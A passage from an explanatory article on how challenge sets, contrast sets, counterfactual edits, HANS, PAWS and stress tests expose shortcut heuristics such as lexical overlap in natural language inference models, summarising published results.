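# Challenge sets, contrast sets and minimal edits as tests of shortcut use in language models

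## What are challenge sets, contrast sets and counterfactually augmented data, and why were they built?

Challenge sets, contrast sets and counterfactually augmented data are collections of examples that researchers write to find out, or to change, what a language model bases its answers on. They were built because a model can do well on a test by using regularities in the wording of the test items, and researchers can't distinguish such a model from one that performs the task by looking at the score alone. Much of the early work concerned natural language inference (NLI), in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither.

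### The task and its data

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, SNLI, which was written by crowd workers. Their instructions included the example premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true if the premise is, so its label is entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, so it is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true of the same scene, so it is a contradiction. About 2,500 workers saw photo captions without the photos and wrote one new sentence per label for each caption. They produced 570,152 sentence pairs, about a hundred times more than any earlier resource of the kind and enough to train neural networks.

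Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used much the same procedure to build MultiNLI (often called MNLI). It has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres, including telephone calls, government reports and fiction. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so MNLI has a "matched" test set from those five and a "mismatched" one from the other five.

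Both corpora follow the usual machine learning practice of collecting one large set of examples and holding some back for testing. The held-back items are new to the model, but they come from the same pool of workers, who followed the same instructions and had the same habits. Suppose a rule with no bearing on inference happens to give the right label for 90% of the pairs. A model that has learned only that rule will score about 90% on the test set, and a larger test set would only measure that score more precisely. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem as systematic gaps, meaning that the collection process missed the inputs for which the simple rule and the correct one give different labels. MNLI's mismatched test set uses different genres, but workers wrote its hypotheses in the same way, so habits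 induced by the writing task can still appear in it.

### Answers without the premise

Two groups showed how large the problem was by hiding the premise from the model. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, representing each one as an unordered bag of words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MNLI it reached 53.9% (matched) and 52.3% (mismatched), compared with about 35% for guessing. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural network and got 69.0% on SNLI. Their hypothesis-only model did clearly better than guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets they tried.

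Without the premise there is no inference to draw, so the wording of the hypothesis must itself carry information about the label. Gururangan and colleagues called such patterns annotation artifacts. To find the words responsible, Poliak and colleagues computed, for each word *w* and label *l*, the share of the word's occurrences that fall under the label:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

In their SNLI tally, all 52 occurrences of "nobody" were in contradictions. Contradictions also made up 88% of the examples containing "sleeping" and 84% of those containing "cat". Examples were mostly neutral if they contained "tall" (93%) or "because" (83%), and mostly entailments if they contained "instrument" or "least" (90% each).

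These cues come from the easy ways workers found to write hypotheses for each label. To contradict a caption, they could say that a person was sleeping, which rules out nearly any activity, or replace a dog with a cat. They could make a sentence neutral by adding a reason or purpose, because the caption rarely gives one. For entailment, they could replace "guitar" with "instrument". Gururangan and colleagues point out that the example in the SNLI instructions may have primed some of these choices, since it contains "animals", "outdoors" and the purpose clause "to catch a stick". Length is also a cue, since half of all SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more tokens are neutral. None of the five words most indicative of contradiction appears in more than 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions, so the classifier has to combine many small cues.

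Replacing the crowd workers with a language model does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained BERT, an early pretrained language model, on SNLI while showing it only the hypotheses. This model scored 72% on SNLI's evaluation data and 88% on pairs that GPT-4 had written. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top cues for contradiction in SNLI.

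These results show that a rule that ignores the premise can get two thirds of SNLI right, but not whether a model that receives both sentences uses such a rule. To investigate this, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into an easy part, which their premise-blind classifier got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong. They then ran three strong NLI models of the time on both parts, with premise and hypothesis in view. The best of these models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. The researchers concluded that the models rely heavily on artifacts.

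That may well be true, but the split is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The hard part consists of the premise-blind classifier's errors, so a model that only copied that classifier would score zero on it. The three models scored well above zero, so they must have been doing a good deal more. The easy items may also be easy for two reasons. One SNLI premise has a man inspecting a uniform, and the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping". The word "sleeping" gives the label away, and the contradiction is also obvious. A model could answer correctly either from that word alone or by comparing the two sentences.

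Some of what a premise-blind model picks up is knowledge about the world rather than an accident of data collection. On one of Poliak and colleagues' datasets, the model correctly accepted a sentence saying that experts were sentient and rejected one saying that a campaign was. Researchers disagree about whether to call such a regularity "spurious".

Testing whether a model relies on an artifact or makes the intended inference requires items on which the two lead to different labels. The collection process seldom produces such items, so someone has to write them.

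### Older tests of the same kind

Researchers were writing test items for language systems before neural networks succeeded at language tasks. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) traces challenge sets to the "test suites" of the 1990s, whose designers wanted systematic coverage and control over the data, whereas an ordinary corpus reflects how often linguistic phenomena occur naturally. *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (2017) used the newer name for a small set of hand-designed sentences, each testing whether a system can handle one structural difference between English and French.

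The minimal pair owes more to the Winograd schema, which Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* as an alternative to the Turing test. In one of their examples, a trophy won't go into a brown suitcase "because it's too big", and the program has to work out which object "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy, but it becomes the suitcase if "big" is changed to "small". Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that the pairing matters because any clue outside the changed word favors the same answer in both sentences, so it must be wrong in one of them. For instance, the rule "choose the noun mentioned last" gets exactly one sentence in each pair right, which is no better than chance.

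The guarantee does not cover clues in the changed word itself. For example, if a sentence says that a racecar zoomed past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program can choose the racecar just because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Levesque and colleagues had to rely on judgment to exclude such pairs. By late 2019, systems had passed 90% accuracy on the standard collection of schemas. Kocijan and colleagues, who included two of the test's three designers, concluded that solving the schemas does not show that a system is capable of commonsense reasoning.

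Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, applied a related idea to question answering. They took SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and added to each paragraph one sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. For example, a leading system correctly answered John Elway when asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. After Jia and Liang appended a sentence about a quarterback Jeff Dean, who "had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered Jeff Dean. A program generated these sentences by swapping words in the question for antonyms or similar names, inserting a fake answer of the right type, and turning the result into a statement. Crowd workers then corrected the statements. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from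 75.4% to 36.4%.

### The three instruments

A **challenge set** is a test set written so that a heuristic chosen in advance gives the wrong answer on a known part of it. The best-known example in natural language inference (NLI) is HANS, which targets the rule that a hypothesis follows from a premise if all its words occur in the premise.

Gardner and colleagues define a **contrast set** as a sample of inputs close to a test item *x*, each with its own correct label. Formally, these are points (x′, y′) with d(x, x′) < ε for some distance d, usually chosen so that y′ differs from the label of *x*. In practice, experts on the dataset make small edits by hand and judge for themselves what counts as small, without computing d. The edits should change the correct answer but preserve any artifacts in the original. The strictest score, contrast consistency, gives credit only when a model gets every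 member of the set right.

**Counterfactually augmented data** (CAD) adds edited examples to the training data. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, gave crowd workers an example and a new target label. They asked the workers to revise the text so that the new label applied, while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. For SNLI, some workers revised the hypothesis and others the premise. The premise edits put the same hypothesis under every label, so within those examples its wording alone no longer predicts the label.

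The table starts from one SNLI pair that Kaushik and colleagues used. The two CAD rows are their workers' edits, and the challenge-set and contrast-set rows are illustrative examples.

| Instrument | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise. | The man has no glasses. | Contradiction | (starting point) |
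| Challenge set, against the rule "negation means contradiction" | A man with no hat and no glasses waits for a bus. | The man has no glasses. | Entailment | Testing |
| Contrast set | An older man **without** glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise. | The man has no glasses. | Entailment | Testing, together with the original |
| Contrast set | (as in the original) | The man has no **hat**. | Neutral | Testing, together with the original |
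| CAD | (as in the original) | The man **wears** glasses. | Entailment | Training |
| CAD | (as in the original) | The man **wears bifocals**. | Neutral | Training |

The same edit could serve in a contrast set or in CAD, but its value as a test depends on what it leaves unchanged. Both contrast-set rows keep the word "no", so a model that follows the negation rule will wrongly label them contradictions. "The man wears glasses" removes both "no" and the contradiction, so a model that relies on "no" could label both the original and the edited version correctly.

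### Kinds of edit, and who picks them

Replacing "with" with "without" is a label-changing edit, meaning that the correct answer changes and a model that keeps its original answer is wrong. Replacing "glasses" with "spectacles" is a label-preserving edit, so the model's answer should stay the same. Both kinds are needed because a program that always answers "contradiction" passes every label-preserving test on the original pair but fails every label-changing one.

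Jia and Liang call a model overly sensitive when it reacts to changes that don't matter and overly stable when it misses changes that do. Their own distractor sentences expose overstability, even though adding one is label-preserving, meaning that the correct answer stays the same. The model treats a sentence about the wrong player and the wrong game as if it answered the question.

Adversarial examples in the strict sense are chosen differently from both kinds of edit. Given a model *f* and an input *x*, the attacker searches for the nearest x′ at which f(x′) differs from f(x). The attacker assumes that such a small change doesn't alter the correct answer, which is reasonable for a few pixels but much less so for a word. The search also makes the examples specific to *f*. Gardner and colleagues tell the writers of contrast sets to work without a model in the loop, so that the set doesn't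 reflect one model's quirks.

Most of the drop in F1 that Jia and Liang found did not depend on searching for the most damaging distractor. On the four models they studied most closely, one approved distractor picked at random lowered the average F1 from about 76% to about 43%. Trying up to five distractors on each model and keeping the most damaging lowered it to 31%. A score after such a search is the worst of several attempts, and the search lowered human F1 too, from 89.2% with a random distractor to 79.5%.

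### What an edit is supposed to reveal

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the underlying question with a medical centre that trains a classifier to find diagnoses in clinical notes from several hospitals. The classifier's accuracy drops at new sites, apparently because it relies on features such as formatting markers. To test this, we would need to know whether its prediction would change if the same patient's note, describing the same condition, came from another hospital. That second note doesn't exist, but someone can write an approximation. A minimal edit tries to do this by changing one feature of the original and keeping the rest fixed, so that we can check whether the output changes.

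Researchers can ask whether a model relies on the word "no" in a hypothesis, or on the words two sentences share. They can investigate this by making controlled changes to the input, without looking inside the model. A wrong answer after an edit shows that the model fails on that input, but researchers still have to infer which feature caused the error, and more than one may fit.

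## How does the HANS dataset test for the lexical-overlap heuristic, and what did it find?

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is a challenge set of 30,000 short sentence pairs. A model that decides entailment by looking for shared words will get half of them wrong. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced it in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* with the example premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". The correct label is entailment, which a model could reach by working out who paid whom or by checking that every word of the hypothesis is in the premise. Swapping "judge" and "actor" in the premise leaves all the hypothesis's words in place, but the hypothesis no longer follows, so only the first method gives the correct label.

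### Three nested heuristics

| Heuristic | A premise entails... | Pair on which it succeeds | Pair on which it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made up of its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
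| Constituent | any complete unit of its parse tree | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

A parse tree shows how the words of a sentence group into phrases and clauses, and each complete group is called a constituent. In "The senator near the lawyer danced", the words "the lawyer danced" appear in a row but don't form a constituent, because "the lawyer" belongs with "near" and it was the senator who danced.

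The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of the lexical-overlap heuristic. This is because every constituent of the premise is an unbroken run of words, and every such run contains only words from the premise. A model that follows the lexical-overlap heuristic will therefore also make the errors of the two narrower ones, but a model that follows only the constituent heuristic can still reject "The lawyer danced".

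### Why a model might learn them

McCoy and colleagues expected models to learn these heuristics because few training examples contradict them. In MNLI's training set, the lexical-overlap heuristic gives the right label for 2,158 pairs and the wrong one for 261. The counts are 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence heuristic, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent heuristic.

Even the 261 exceptions may not do much to discourage a model from using the heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model can get these right by learning a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise has a negation, and keep using lexical overlap everywhere else. The other 128 pairs count more directly against the heuristic. In one of them, consistency is a subcategory of accuracy in the premise, and the hypothesis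 reverses the two.

In a pilot study, *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*, McCoy and Linzen (2018) had already found signs of the negation shortcut. They trained five recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word, on MNLI and tested them on 88 pairs such as "The Knights believed the story was awful" and "The Knights believed the story". The networks got between 3% and 24% right, mostly on premises that contained a word like "no" or "not". These words had no bearing on the answer, but when the researchers removed them, accuracy fell to between 0% and 3%.

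In this strict form, the heuristic applies to only 2,419 of the 392,702 pairs in the MNLI training set, or about 0.6%, so it can't account for much of a model's MNLI score. A looser rule, that entailment becomes more likely as the sentences share more words, would apply to far more pairs.

McCoy and colleagues also thought that a model's design might favor one heuristic over another. A model that ignores word order might be prone to the lexical-overlap heuristic, one that reads words in sequence to the subsequence heuristic, and one that works from a parse tree to the constituent heuristic.

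### How the researchers built the dataset

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each heuristic. The heuristic gives the right label on five and the wrong label on the other five. One of the subsequence templates is "The N₁ P the N₂ V" → "The N₂ V", where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. It produces pairs like "The lawyer by the actor ran" → "The actor ran". A program generated 1,000 examples from each template, or 10,000 per heuristic. The researchers kept the examples for the three heuristics separate, so no hypothesis in the lexical-overlap group is an unbroken run of the premise's words, and none in the subsequence group is a constituent of the premise.

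Many constructions appear under both labels. Passive premises, for example, appear with hypotheses that follow from them and with hypotheses that don't, so a model can't do well by learning to give every passive premise the same answer.

The researchers also tried to rule out other explanations for a model's answers, such as a hypothesis being implausible on its own. If a template turned "The student read the book" into "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis because books can't read, without comparing it to the premise. The researchers therefore chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that either a lawyer or a doctor could be the one visiting the other.

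The other control concerns verbs. Recognizing that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" doesn't entail "The doctor believed the lawyer" requires knowing that a whole clause can follow "believed". It would be unfair to test this on a model trained only on sentences like "I believed the man", so McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each sentence pattern the template relies on.

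HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction are often hard to tell apart in these sentences. For example, "The judge helped the actor" leaves open whether the actor also helped the judge, which makes "The actor helped the judge" neutral. But most readers would take the premise to suggest that the actor didn't help the judge, which is close to a contradiction. Each model chose among its usual three labels, and both "neutral" and "contradiction" counted as non-entailment.

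### What the four models did

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches words between the two sentences without any information about word order. ESIM processes the words of each sentence in order. SPINN combines words into phrases by following a supplied parse tree. BERT, the strongest of the four, was first pretrained on a large body of general text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

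| Model | MNLI test set | Entailment: overlap | Entailment: subsequence | Entailment: constituent | Non-entailment: overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Accuracy on each label helps distinguish use of the lexical-overlap heuristic from guessing or general difficulty with the sentences. A model that follows the heuristic should score near 100% where entailment is correct and near 0% where it is not, and all four models came close to that. A model that guesses gets about half of each label right, and one that has difficulty with the sentences should lose accuracy on both labels. BERT's average over the six HANS columns is about 55%, which on its own could also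 result from guessing.

With HANS, the researchers could say before running a model which items it would get wrong if it used the heuristic. The results could have contradicted that prediction, so they are stronger evidence than a lower score alone, although other rules could produce the same errors. Jia and Liang's distractor sentences, for example, roughly halved the scores of question-answering systems, but no particular shortcut implies a score of 36% rather than 50% or 20%.

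SPINN did somewhat better than DA and ESIM on non-entailed subsequences and constituents, although all three learned from the same data. McCoy and colleagues infer that MNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics, and that a model built around parse trees can use that evidence better.

People also found HANS hard, but their errors had a different pattern from the models'. The researchers recruited 200 crowd workers and kept the 95 who answered ten simple control items correctly. These workers got 76% of the HANS items right, while workers from the same platform had scored 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists who didn't know the project scored 97%. Some of the sentences are known to mislead readers: in earlier psychological research, some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" later said that Jerry had played the violin. But the crowd workers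 scored 75% when entailment was correct and 77% when it wasn't, so a habit of answering "entailment" can't explain their errors.

### Do the models follow one simple rule?

If BERT answered "entailment" whenever the premise contained all the words of the hypothesis, it would score 0% on all fifteen non-entailment templates. BERT actually scored 2% or less on seven of them, between 6% and 10% on three, and between 18% and 50% on the other five. In the lexical-overlap group, it got 39% right on conjunctions and 0% on subject-object swaps, such as the premise "The judge called the lawyer" with the hypothesis "The lawyer called the judge". On conditionals such as "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it got 49% right when the hypothesis was "The doctor resigned" and 0% when it was "The lawyer danced".

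These scores are easier to interpret when compared with BERT's answers on similar premises where entailment is correct. The next table converts BERT's accuracy into the share of pairs it labelled "entailment".

| Construction | Entailment is correct | BERT answers "entailment" | Entailment is wrong | BERT answers "entailment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | The authors were supported by the tourists. → The tourists supported the authors. | 100% | The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 100% |
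| Conjunction | The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors. → The secretaries saw the actors. | 77% | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | 61% |
| Clause after a linking word | Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. → The banker ran. | 100% | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. → The senators ran. | about 50% |
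| Main clause beside it | Although the secretaries slept, the judges danced. → The judges danced. | 100% | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. → The doctors resigned. | 100% |

Some of BERT's 39% on conjunctions must come from a general reluctance to answer "entailment" after this kind of premise rather than from understanding, because it also rejected 23% of the conjunction pairs it should have accepted. BERT did distinguish between linking words. It always accepted the clause after words like "because", but only about half of those after words like "unless" and "if". It still accepted the main clause every time, so it had probably learned something about the words that introduce a clause but not what a conditional sentence means as a whole.

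Even the decomposable attention model (DA) correctly labelled 14% of the cases in which a linking word introduces a non-entailed clause. DA can't identify which clause the linking word introduces, so it must have been responding to the presence of particular words.

The lexical-overlap heuristic is therefore better described as BERT's default than as a rule without exceptions. BERT answered "entailment" by default when the premise contained every word of the hypothesis, but certain words and constructions sometimes overrode this. Which constructions did so depended partly on chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the same model, and accuracy on subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66% across the copies.

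BERT's scores don't follow the nesting of the heuristics either. It did worse on non-entailed subsequences (4%) than on non-entailed constituents (16%), although constituents are a kind of subsequence. McCoy and colleagues suggest that either the sentences they chose for the subsequence group happened to be harder, or BERT applies the broader heuristic but makes exceptions for some constituents. A much larger model also did worst on subsequences. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that the 530-billion-parameter model, given 32 worked examples in its prompt, was almost perfect on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs but less reliable when the hypothesis appeared word for word in the premise.

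### PAWS: the same heuristic in paraphrase detection

A model that has to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing can use a similar shortcut. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, found that Quora Question Pairs, a collection of 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, has only about 1,000 pairs in which both questions use exactly the same words. About 80% of those are paraphrases, so the collection gives a model few examples from which to learn that "flights from New York to Florida" differs in meaning from "flights from Florida to New York".

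PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) contains 108,463 pairs with high word overlap. Zhang and colleagues started from real sentences and used two methods to produce new versions of them:

- **Word swapping.** A program labels each word or name by type, such as adjective or location, and puts the words back into slots of the same type in a different order. A language model scores the results, and the program discards a new sentence if it is much less probable than the original. This produces pairs like "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?".
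- **Back translation.** A translation system turns a sentence into German and back into English, which usually preserves the meaning but changes some words or their order. The researchers keep only results that still share most of their words with the original.

Swapping mostly gives non-paraphrases, and back translation gives paraphrases about 95% of the time. If Zhang and colleagues had only pooled the two, a model might have learned to recognize which method produced a pair instead of comparing the meanings. So for the Wikipedia pairs, they also paired swapped sentences with back-translated ones and inferred the labels from human judgments of the original pairs. Five people judged each generated pair, and the researchers used only the pairs on which at least four agreed.

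As a result, a model can infer little about the answer from word overlap. *Towards Structure-aware Paraphrase Identification with Phrase Alignment Using Sentence Encoders* (2022) measured word overlap in several paraphrase datasets and found that it was about the same for paraphrases and non-paraphrases in PAWS. In two older datasets, non-paraphrases shared fewer words than paraphrases did.

BERT scored 90.5% on ordinary Quora pairs after training on them, but 33.5% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. The other five models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored between 29% and 39%. About 31% of these pairs are paraphrases, so a model that called every pair a paraphrase would score about 31%. The scores suggest that the models called nearly every pair a paraphrase. This evidence is less direct than it is for HANS, because Zhang and colleagues report a single accuracy for both labels.

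Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS to 85.0%, with no loss on ordinary Quora pairs. A simple model that represents a sentence by its individual words and adjacent word pairs improved only from 29.0% to 30.0%. BERT could evidently use word order but hadn't learned to do so from the original data, whereas the simple model had too little information about order to benefit. Training on HANS-like examples also raised BERT's HANS scores sharply.

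### Stress tests: lowering the overlap

HANS and PAWS keep the shared words and change the correct answer. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) included a test that does the reverse, changing the word overlap while keeping the correct answer. They had attributed 29% of a sample of errors by a leading MNLI model to word overlap. The model tended to predict "entailment" when the sentences shared many words and "neutral" when they shared very few.

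To test this on a larger scale, they added "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis in MNLI's development set. Adding a statement that is always true can't change whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, so the label stays the same, but the two sentences share a smaller proportion of their words. People who labelled a sample of the edited pairs agreed with the original labels 91% of the time.

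Six models scored 64–74% on the unedited pairs from genres they were trained on, but only 47–58% with the added phrase. Wrong answers of "neutral" rose from 33–39% of each model's errors to 43–86%. Naik and colleagues concluded that the models rely on word overlap as a sign of entailment and default to "neutral" without it.

Their own results give a reason to doubt that lower overlap was the whole cause. In another test, they added the same phrase five times to the premise, which doesn't reduce the number of words the hypothesis shares with it. Three of the six models lost even more accuracy than when the phrase was in the hypothesis. The models may have handled the odd phrase badly. According to *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020), later models kept nearly all their accuracy when the phrase was in the premise, but they remained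 vulnerable to added phrases with strong negation words.

Naik and colleagues also built a high-overlap test by pairing each sentence with a copy in which one word was replaced by its antonym, such as "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". The six models scored between 6% and 36% on the pairs from familiar genres, and about 86% of their wrong answers were "entailment". This is closer to the HANS result, but the correct label is always contradiction, so a model that always answered "contradiction" would get every pair right. HANS avoids this problem by including equal numbers of pairs on which the heuristic is right and wrong.

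### Full overlap and partial overlap

The HANS sentences come from templates and can sound unnatural, so it matters whether the same bias appears in sentences that people wrote. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, trained BERT on MNLI and sorted the SNLI pairs by the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise:

overlap = |h ∩ p| / |h|

When the overlap was complete, BERT got 99.7% of the entailment pairs right and 13.3% of the non-entailment pairs. This supports the HANS result with ordinary crowd-written text. When the overlap was at least 80% but not complete, however, BERT got 83.0% of the non-entailment pairs right. Apparently, one or two words missing from the premise were enough to stop it from answering "entailment" by default.

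*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike* (2022) reports that models trained on MNLI correctly classified 56.2% of the non-entailment pairs in HANS, but 93.6% of those in MNLI with more than 80% overlap. The paper points out that HANS also requires knowledge of constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences beginning with "Probably", so overlap may not explain all of the errors. The difference in scores may also arise because the MNLI pairs include many kinds of partial overlap, where Rajaee and colleagues found little bias.

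Rajaee and colleagues found that BERT also has the opposite bias, a tendency to predict non-entailment when few words overlap. Adding "and true is true" was meant to expose this bias. On pairs with some overlap but less than 20%, BERT got 96.7% of the non-entailment pairs right but only 55.5% of the entailment pairs. HANS can't detect this bias because its hypotheses use only words from the premise. Three training methods that improved BERT's accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS barely reduced it.

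## Does failing a challenge set show that the model uses the heuristic?

Failing a challenge set is evidence that a model uses the targeted heuristic, but other causes can produce the same failure. A model that follows the lexical-overlap heuristic will get the non-entailment half of HANS wrong. A model might also get it wrong because it has trouble processing the sentences, or because its three labels don't match the two in HANS. To choose between these explanations, researchers have to test what else each one predicts.

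### Other explanations for a low score

| Explanation | What else it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model follows the heuristic | Nearly all errors fall where the heuristic gives the wrong label |
| The model's labels don't match the test's labels | The score changes if researchers convert the labels differently or train the model on the test's labels |
| The wording is so unusual that people err too | People make similar errors, and the model also errs on equally odd sentences where entailment is correct |
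| The training data had too few examples of the construction | A few added examples correct the errors |
| The architecture can't represent the distinction | The errors remain however many examples researchers add |

A shortage of examples or a limited architecture could cause a model to use the heuristic, so neither explanation for a failure rules out heuristic use. But mismatched labels and unusual wording could lower the score of a model that doesn't use the heuristic.

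McCoy and colleagues tested in two ways whether models fail on HANS because they were trained with three labels while HANS has only two. In the first test, they added together the probabilities of "neutral" and "contradiction", which HANS counts as non-entailment. A model that gives "entailment" 40%, "neutral" 35% and "contradiction" 25% would then answer "non-entailment", with 60%, instead of "entailment". Adding the probabilities made little difference, because the models almost always gave more than half of the probability to one label. The researchers also retrained the models on a version of MNLI with "neutral" and "contradiction" merged. BERT then got 4%, 2% and 20% right on the three non-entailment groups, compared with 16%, 4% and 16% with three labels.

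Unusual wording is harder to rule out as the reason BERT fails on HANS, since crowd workers also found HANS hard. But their errors, unlike BERT's, were split about equally between the entailment and non-entailment labels. BERT also correctly labeled as entailment every pair like "The tourists by the actor called the authors" and "The tourists called the authors", even though the first sentence is just as odd.

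It is still possible that a model answers "entailment" whenever a sentence is unfamiliar, regardless of overlap. HANS can't test this, because every pair has complete overlap. Rajaee and colleagues' results on SNLI make it less likely. On ordinary crowd-written sentences, BERT made the same errors when the overlap was complete and far fewer when it was nearly complete.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

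Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell whether a failure comes from the training data or from the model. They take a model that does well on its original test set but badly on a challenge set, and train it further on a small number of challenge examples. They stop when accuracy on held-back original data has not improved for five passes, then retest the model on both sets.

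| Result of the extra training | How Liu and colleagues interpret it | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|
| The model does well on both sets | The original data lacked variety | Word overlap, negation |
| Neither score changes | The model has a more basic weakness | Spelling errors, length mismatch |
| The score on the original set falls | The two datasets conflict in some way, for example because one has artifacts that the other lacks | Numerical reasoning, Jia and Liang's distractors |

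The five language inference tests in the table come from Naik and colleagues' stress tests, and the models were ESIM and the decomposable attention model (DA). The word-overlap test adds "and true is true" to each hypothesis, and the negation test adds "and false is not true". On both tests, ESIM needed 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI's training set, to close more than 90% of the gap between its original and challenge scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that these tests exploit easily corrected gaps in the training data.

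A narrower explanation is possible because every example in the word-overlap test contains the same added phrase. A model could learn to ignore that phrase and still rely on overlap everywhere else. To rule this out, researchers would have to retest the model with a different phrase.

The spelling test contains misspelled words, such as "ordets" for "orders". Extra training didn't much improve either model, or a version of ESIM that also processes words letter by letter. The length mismatch test, which adds "and true is true" five times to the premise, is less informative because ESIM scored only 2.5% below its original score, so there was little to recover. A failure to improve also doesn't prove that the architecture can't learn the distinction, since the extra training may have been too little or of the wrong kind.

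The numerical-reasoning test asks, for example, whether someone with 350 pounds of cement has less than 750 pounds. ESIM closed the whole gap after extra training on 100 examples, and DA after 750, but both lost accuracy on MNLI. The models are unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that the challenge set had annotation artifacts of its own, which the extra training let the models learn. About 35% of the test's hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. Three rules based on patterns like this are enough to get over 80% of the test right.

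Something similar probably happened with Jia and Liang's distractor sentences. After 400 examples, BiDAF, a question-answering model, closed more than 60% of the gap, but its score on the original questions fell by 7%. The distractor is always the last sentence of the paragraph, so the model could improve by ignoring that sentence.

The method is also uninformative if nearly all the challenge examples have the same label. Training on a few examples from Naik and colleagues' antonym test, for instance, would only teach a model to answer "contradiction" every time.

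A result can fit more than one of the outcomes in the table. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) tested RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on inferences from Wikipedia tables. The model ignored relevant rows, responded too strongly to artifacts in the hypotheses, and relied on knowledge from pretraining when it conflicted with those tables. Training on edited examples didn't correct these problems, and it lowered the model's overall performance. These results suggest both a weakness in the model, because the problems persisted, and a conflict between the datasets, because overall performance fell.

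Inoculation measures what a model can learn from a few more examples, so it is evidence mainly about the cause of a failure. It is weaker evidence about the rule the model followed before the extra training. A model that had relied on overlap could recover after 100 examples, but so could one that the added phrase had only confused.

### Adding HANS-like examples to the training data

McCoy and colleagues ran a larger experiment of this kind on HANS. They retrained their four models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs, about 8% of the size of MNLI's training set. The new pairs used the same thirty templates as HANS but included none of its examples.

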